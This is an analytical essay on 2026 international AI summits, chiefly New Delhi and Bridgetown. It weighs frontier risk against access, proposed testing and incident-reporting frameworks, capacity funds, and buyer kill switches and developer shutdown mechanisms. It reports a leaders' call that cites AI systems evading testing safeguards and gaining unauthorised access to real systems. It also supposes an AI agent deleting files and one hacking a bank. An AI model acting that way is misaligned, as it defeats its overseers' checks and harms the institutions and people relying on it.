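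American policy could explain more about New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI and promoted exports of American technology in his speech there, according to The Asia Group. The United States then signed a declaration that repeats the word "voluntary" ten times and proposes no international oversight. But India had already told its parliament in December that it didn't want immediate binding rules. Since neither government wanted such rules, the text can't show which of them asked for a voluntary declaration.

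#### The missing word

The late change from "safe" to "secure" is harder to attribute to India alone, because its government used the word "safe" both before and after the summit. On 7 July 2026 an Indian minister told the UN dialogue in Geneva that India wanted an AI future that was "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). The subject has not become unpopular in India either. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warns that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

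So Indian negotiators may have given up the word to please somebody else, and the American government is an obvious candidate. They may also have expected an objection that nobody made, or preferred a broader term. The change fits the British and American governments' new vocabulary, but that doesn't prove the negotiators made it to please anyone. Successive drafts with each country's comments would settle the question.

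#### Industry

Companies had reasons to like the New Delhi text, which relies on voluntary measures led by industry. The summit also helped them announce enormous investments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". Chandrasekhar and Ávila go further, arguing that the companies' own pledges are meant to spread AI as widely as possible, with little regard for the harm to people or the environment.

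However, the fact that companies benefited is weak evidence that they influenced the agenda, and they didn't all want the same thing. Sixteen of them had signed commitments on severe risks at Seoul. After Paris, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to the dangers of advanced AI. Neither Fortune's account nor Chandrasekhar and Ávila's shows a company asking a host to remove frontier risk from the agenda.

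#### Did frontier risk stand in the way of a broad agreement?

Kulkarni argues instead that moving from harms to benefits let governments with very different views agree, and points to the number of signatures: 29 at Bletchley, 11 in Seoul, 60 in Paris and 91 in New Delhi.

These numbers partly reflect the guest lists. Britain kept the Bletchley meeting small, while more than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi. In Seoul, the leaders' declaration had 11 signatories, but the ministers' statement, which has detailed passages on weapons and loss of control, had 28. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley text, which contained the word "catastrophic", so the subject didn't make agreement impossible in 2023.

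By 2026 the American government had changed, and a paragraph on frontier risk might have kept the United States from signing the New Delhi declaration. A host that wants many signatures has good reason to cut whatever the most reluctant country dislikes, and India may have judged that having both American and Chinese signatures mattered more than including such a paragraph. If so, frontier risk was left out to secure American support rather than to meet a demand from the Global South. However, the published record doesn't show whether anyone ever proposed a paragraph on it.

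## Did the Bridgetown summit join the two agendas?

Barbados and the United Nations held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, nine months after governments left frontier risk out of the New Delhi declaration. The hosts gave a clearer reason for joining frontier risk and access than governments had in any of the four earlier summit texts. So far the summit has led to requests and proposals, but nobody has reported any funding.

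### How the summit came about

The UN had already put both subjects on one programme in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists sessions on AI's risks and opportunities, on the AI gaps between countries, and on human oversight. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* also quotes him on how safety could help AI spread. If countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, he said, "safety travels with the technology". For example, a clinic in Malawi that bought a foreign model would then get test results it could understand.

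The Dialogue reached far more countries than Bletchley had. According to allAfrica, Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because UNESCO's members, which include nearly every country, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The figure is more plausible as a count of countries missing from the smaller forums where most of the bargaining happens.

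When the UN set up the Dialogue, UN News (2025) expected it to become the world's main venue for the subject, with an annual report from the UN's scientific panel. By September 2026, some participants were impatient for governments to act. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argued that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already existed.

That month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Fewer than 70 of the UN's 193 members are high-income countries, so at least about half of those leaders must have come from developing countries. Some of them may have worried about missing out on AI rather than about catastrophe. Global Issues reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters the Bridgetown summit would build on this momentum.

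Gill's office expected about 150 people, in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives and heads of AI safety institutes. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts. In the end more than 250 delegates took part, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

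### Why Barbados chose safety

Barbados isn't quite a developing country in the usual sense. The World Bank classes it as high-income, while the UN counts it among the small island developing states. But it must live with technology and rules that others make, which is the problem critics of Bletchley described. Britain invited no Caribbean state to Bletchley. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them.

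Barbados is also becoming more exposed. Mottley told the closing press conference that the country has been digitising many of its records over the past three or four years, including those of the transatlantic slave trade. Criminals abroad can lock or steal a digital archive. She called AI that acts on its own without safeguards a threat to national security. Verum Signal's fact-check of the event, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), rates that claim as plausible.

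Her experience of climate diplomacy probably mattered too. Barbados chairs the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries that suffer from emissions they mostly didn't cause. It is using a method it knows from climate diplomacy when it hosts a summit on a dangerous technology that others developed.

谭 reports that Mottley called safety and inclusion inseparable, because a state that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. The Paris signatories had argued that countries need trust and safety to benefit from AI, whereas Mottley argued that they need skills and institutions to be safe. Her argument gives people worried about frontier risk a reason to pay for training in the Caribbean. That training would do more to limit the damage from an attack than to stop a company abroad from building a dangerous model.

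### Does the Bridgetown call pass the four-step test?

The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. News reports summarise it without quoting its wording, so nobody can use them to weigh its verbs as one can weigh the "resolve" and "welcome" of the Bletchley Declaration. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) attributes one appeal directly to the call: governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations should invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reports the other main requests as coming from participants:

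- support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control
- stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, especially in the Global South
- a basic level of computing power for every country, through shared regional pools of GPUs

Together, these complete the first step, naming both frontier risk and access. The call's title mentions safety, but if its text contains only the appeal for investment, the call may not complete that step on its own.

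Mottley's argument meets the second step by giving a reason why one agenda matters to the other. The third step, a joint measure, depends on details that nobody has settled. Investment in "AI capacity" could pay for a team that tests dangerous models or for a course in writing prompts. The request for stronger institutions is closer to a joint measure because it could cover incident response teams.

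The fourth step is to carry out the measure, and governments have had less than two weeks since the summit to do so. Their obligation is also weaker than after New Delhi. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, so delegates didn't have to agree on a text. An American diplomat's presence therefore doesn't mean that the United States supports the call.

The hosts' decision to ask for less commitment had some merit because it avoided the risk that a government opposed to human control of frontier models would block a negotiated text. The COP31 climate talks in Turkey had collapsed in this way the day before the summit, after oil-producing states opposed stronger commitments and countries split over whether to mention fossil fuels.

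The organisers also held a separate roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. This guaranteed some time for access, but separate discussions can leave specialists talking mostly to others in their own field.

#### What would a regional pool of chips do?

Suppose ten island states each need 50 AI chips for one month a year, to adapt a model to local dialects or test a product. If each bought its own, they would need 500 chips, which would sit idle for eleven months of the year. If they booked different months, they could share 50 chips, along with one building, one power supply and one team of engineers. This is why pooling suits small countries with occasional needs better than national data centres do.

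A shared pool of chips works less well in an emergency. If criminals attacked banking software that all ten states used, every government would want the chips at once. The members would have to agree beforehand who goes first. They might also want spare capacity outside the region, since one hurricane could damage both a data centre and the cables that connect it to the islands.

As reported, the proposal is mainly about access. Members could also use it for safety by reserving some hours for evaluation. A pool of 50 chips could let Caribbean researchers test an open model as large as Kimi K3, which few of their governments could run alone. Without reserved hours, universities and start-ups could easily fill the schedule with other work.

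The region may soon have somewhere to discuss such rules. Leaders of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) agreed at their last meeting to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI.

### Guterres's framework

Guterres wants governments to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and develop it within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic rules on transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't put these into practice alone. Global Issues quotes Gill as saying of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

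Common testing would save small countries a lot of work. Suppose Singapore tests a medical chatbot and publishes the results in a format that Barbados also uses. Officials in Bridgetown could then skip the general tests and check what Singapore didn't, such as whether the chatbot understands a patient who speaks Bajan, the local creole. Guterres told the summit that countries need the capacity to test systems in local contexts, and he pointed to the UN panel's advice to test them in local languages.

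Tests before release find only the problems that somebody thought to look for, so Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses after release. If a nurse notices that a translation tool has confused two drugs and corrects the error in time, no patient is harmed, but a report could warn hospitals in other countries. A shared reporting system would need common terms so that countries don't classify the same failure differently, one as a serious incident and another as a routine bug.

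Oversight is the hard part. Gill says the framework isn't regulation, yet Guterres wants independent evaluation of advanced models. Without legal powers, the evaluators would depend on companies to give them access. A company that fears a bad result could offer an older model or too little time to test it. Some governments could make access compulsory under their own laws, but the two governments that matter most are those of the United States and China.

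Guterres also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". The published elements of the framework include no way to slow a developer down. Smith, speaking for Microsoft, agreed that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but thought AI should spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Both goals can be reasonable if the products that spread are narrow and well tested, while developers take longer over the most capable models. Nobody at the summit seems to have explicitly made that distinction.

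### The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building

Guterres also proposes a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building "aiming at three billion dollars", the amount he had called for in New Delhi. At the press conference he attributed the idea to the UN General Assembly, but Verum Signal found that he had proposed the fund to the Assembly himself. A proposal from the Assembly would have governments' support, while this one comes from an official who leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to find the money, and Xinhua reports calls for investment at the summit but no pledges.

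If donors provided $3 billion and the UN divided it equally among roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries, each would get about $23 million. That could pay for a small response team for years, plus language data and training, but buying chips would use it up quickly. A fund would therefore have to choose between giving each country a small amount and financing a few things that many countries can share.

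Climate funds are a discouraging precedent. In Bridgetown, Mottley complained that Nepal had received only $20 million from the UN's loss and damage fund after a disaster. That money, which the fund had set aside after floods in August 2026, covered less than 1% of the estimated cost of recovery. Nepal had also secured a separate $20 million, but nearly all the cost remained uncovered. A health minister can learn little from a $3 billion target about when money will arrive.

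The fund could end up paying only for access to AI. Guterres described its purpose as helping developing countries benefit fully from AI, a description that does not require spending on frontier risk. Donors could change this by setting aside a share of the money for evaluation and incident response.

### Should a buyer be able to switch a model off?

Mottley made her most specific demand in a public conversation with Guterres. When asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and added that the switch should be "a condition of the sale".

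Such a switch would be fairly easy to build for a model that a company runs on its own computers. The contract could let an authorised Barbadian official suspend all government accounts, and the company's servers would then refuse requests from those accounts. The model would keep working for everyone else. If a tax office's AI agent started deleting files, suspending the accounts could limit the damage within minutes.

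A buyer's switch would not stop an attacker abroad. Someone using the same model from another country to break into a Barbadian bank would have a different account, which only the developer could suspend. With an open-weight model, the attacker might run a copy that no company controls. The switch therefore protects a country from the systems that country uses, but only partly from frontier AI in general.

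Using the switch would also be dangerous if a hospital depended on the model, so Barbados would need another supplier or a manual procedure ready beforehand. Still, Mottley is asking for a power that others already have over her country. When the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June, foreign customers lost access without any say.

She gave the same answer on liability, agreeing that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. This would give developers a reason to prevent such attacks. But a court would first have to decide whether the fault lay with the developer, the customer who instructed the agent, or the bank that failed to fix a flaw. If the developer had no property in Barbados, the bank might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. A purchase contract could settle some of this in advance, such as by naming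 a court and requiring insurance, though it would bind only companies that sell to Barbados.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the Finnish president's office published two months earlier, on 21 September, went into more detail on frontier risk. The prime minister of Norway and the president and prime minister of Finland head the list of signatories. The signatories cite AI systems that have got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want action on these risks "without widening the gap between countries in access" to AI's benefits.

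The leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for independent evaluators with enough access to do their job. A company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors, so this requires legislation. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This revives an idea that disappeared in Paris, after ministers in Seoul had wanted thresholds by early 2025.

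The request for evaluation in all regions joins the two agendas, at least on paper, because it would help Kenya judge both the products it buys and the dangers it faces. But the leaders offer no money for it, and they mention access to AI's benefits only as something that action on risk shouldn't harm.

The list published on 21 September covers 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the countries are low- or middle-income: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. None is among the world's poorest. Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but they are rich. The United States, China, India and Barbados aren't on the list.

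Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa chose to sign a text specifically about controlling frontier models, and they had no summit host to thank. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of concern than an endorsement at Bletchley. Norway gives a lot of foreign aid, so diplomatic politeness may still have played a part. South Africa's support is also notable because the country isn't on India's list of signatories to the New Delhi declaration.

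*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the Commission had backed the call by 22 September. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had done so. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call. The participants' request for human control of frontier models fits her account, though as a Finnish minister she had good reason to emphasise Finland's influence.

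### The Paris Call

Macron has promoted a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. Some reports call it the Paris Call for AI Safety, probably because the French word *sécurité* can mean either. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 November that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the call was too weak.

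A shutdown mechanism lets a developer turn off a model, whereas Mottley wants the buyer to make that decision. Neither the developer's mechanism nor the buyer's switch can turn off downloaded copies, which matters for Mistral because it publishes open-weight models. None of the four companies named on 10 November is Chinese.

The signature counts for the two calls changed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call |
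|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | – |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | – |
| 20 November | 32 states and the Commission | 17 states and 10 AI developers |
| 23 November | – | 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders |

Gill gave the totals for 20 November, and Macron gave the total for 23 November. Neither named the governments supporting the Paris Call, so the numbers don't show how many developing countries support it.

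Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the call's principles to sell in a market. This could give the call some of the force CeSIA found missing. The European Union has about 450 million people, and few developers would give up a market of that size to avoid including a shutdown mechanism. Customers in Barbados might then benefit from the same mechanism without having to bargain for it. But European officials would decide which safeguards were good enough. Governments would also have to limit the condition to frontier developers, or a small company in Lagos could face costs meant for companies like OpenAI.

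### What could Geneva take up?

Switzerland, which hosts the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, has no obligation to continue Bridgetown's work. Bridgetown was outside the host-led series, and the Swiss government can choose its own themes, as earlier hosts did. Swissinfo has reported that a Swiss minister wants a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in which companies, researchers and civil society groups have a real part alongside governments. That would affect who gets to speak but wouldn't guarantee that either frontier risk or access is on the agenda.

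A session on multilingual public AI would suit Switzerland as host, because in 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Swiss officials might also welcome work on international testing standards, since Geneva is home to many UN agencies. These are guesses, and other governments can still try to change Switzerland's preferences.

The Geneva summit could help with Guterres's framework, since it takes place five months before his one-year target of November 2027. Ministers could, for example, agree on a common form for reporting incidents and find donors to fund a trial in a few countries. Kenya and South Africa could ask for this in preparatory meetings, since their presidents have already endorsed shared incident reporting, but they would need to do so before Swiss officials circulate a nearly finished text.
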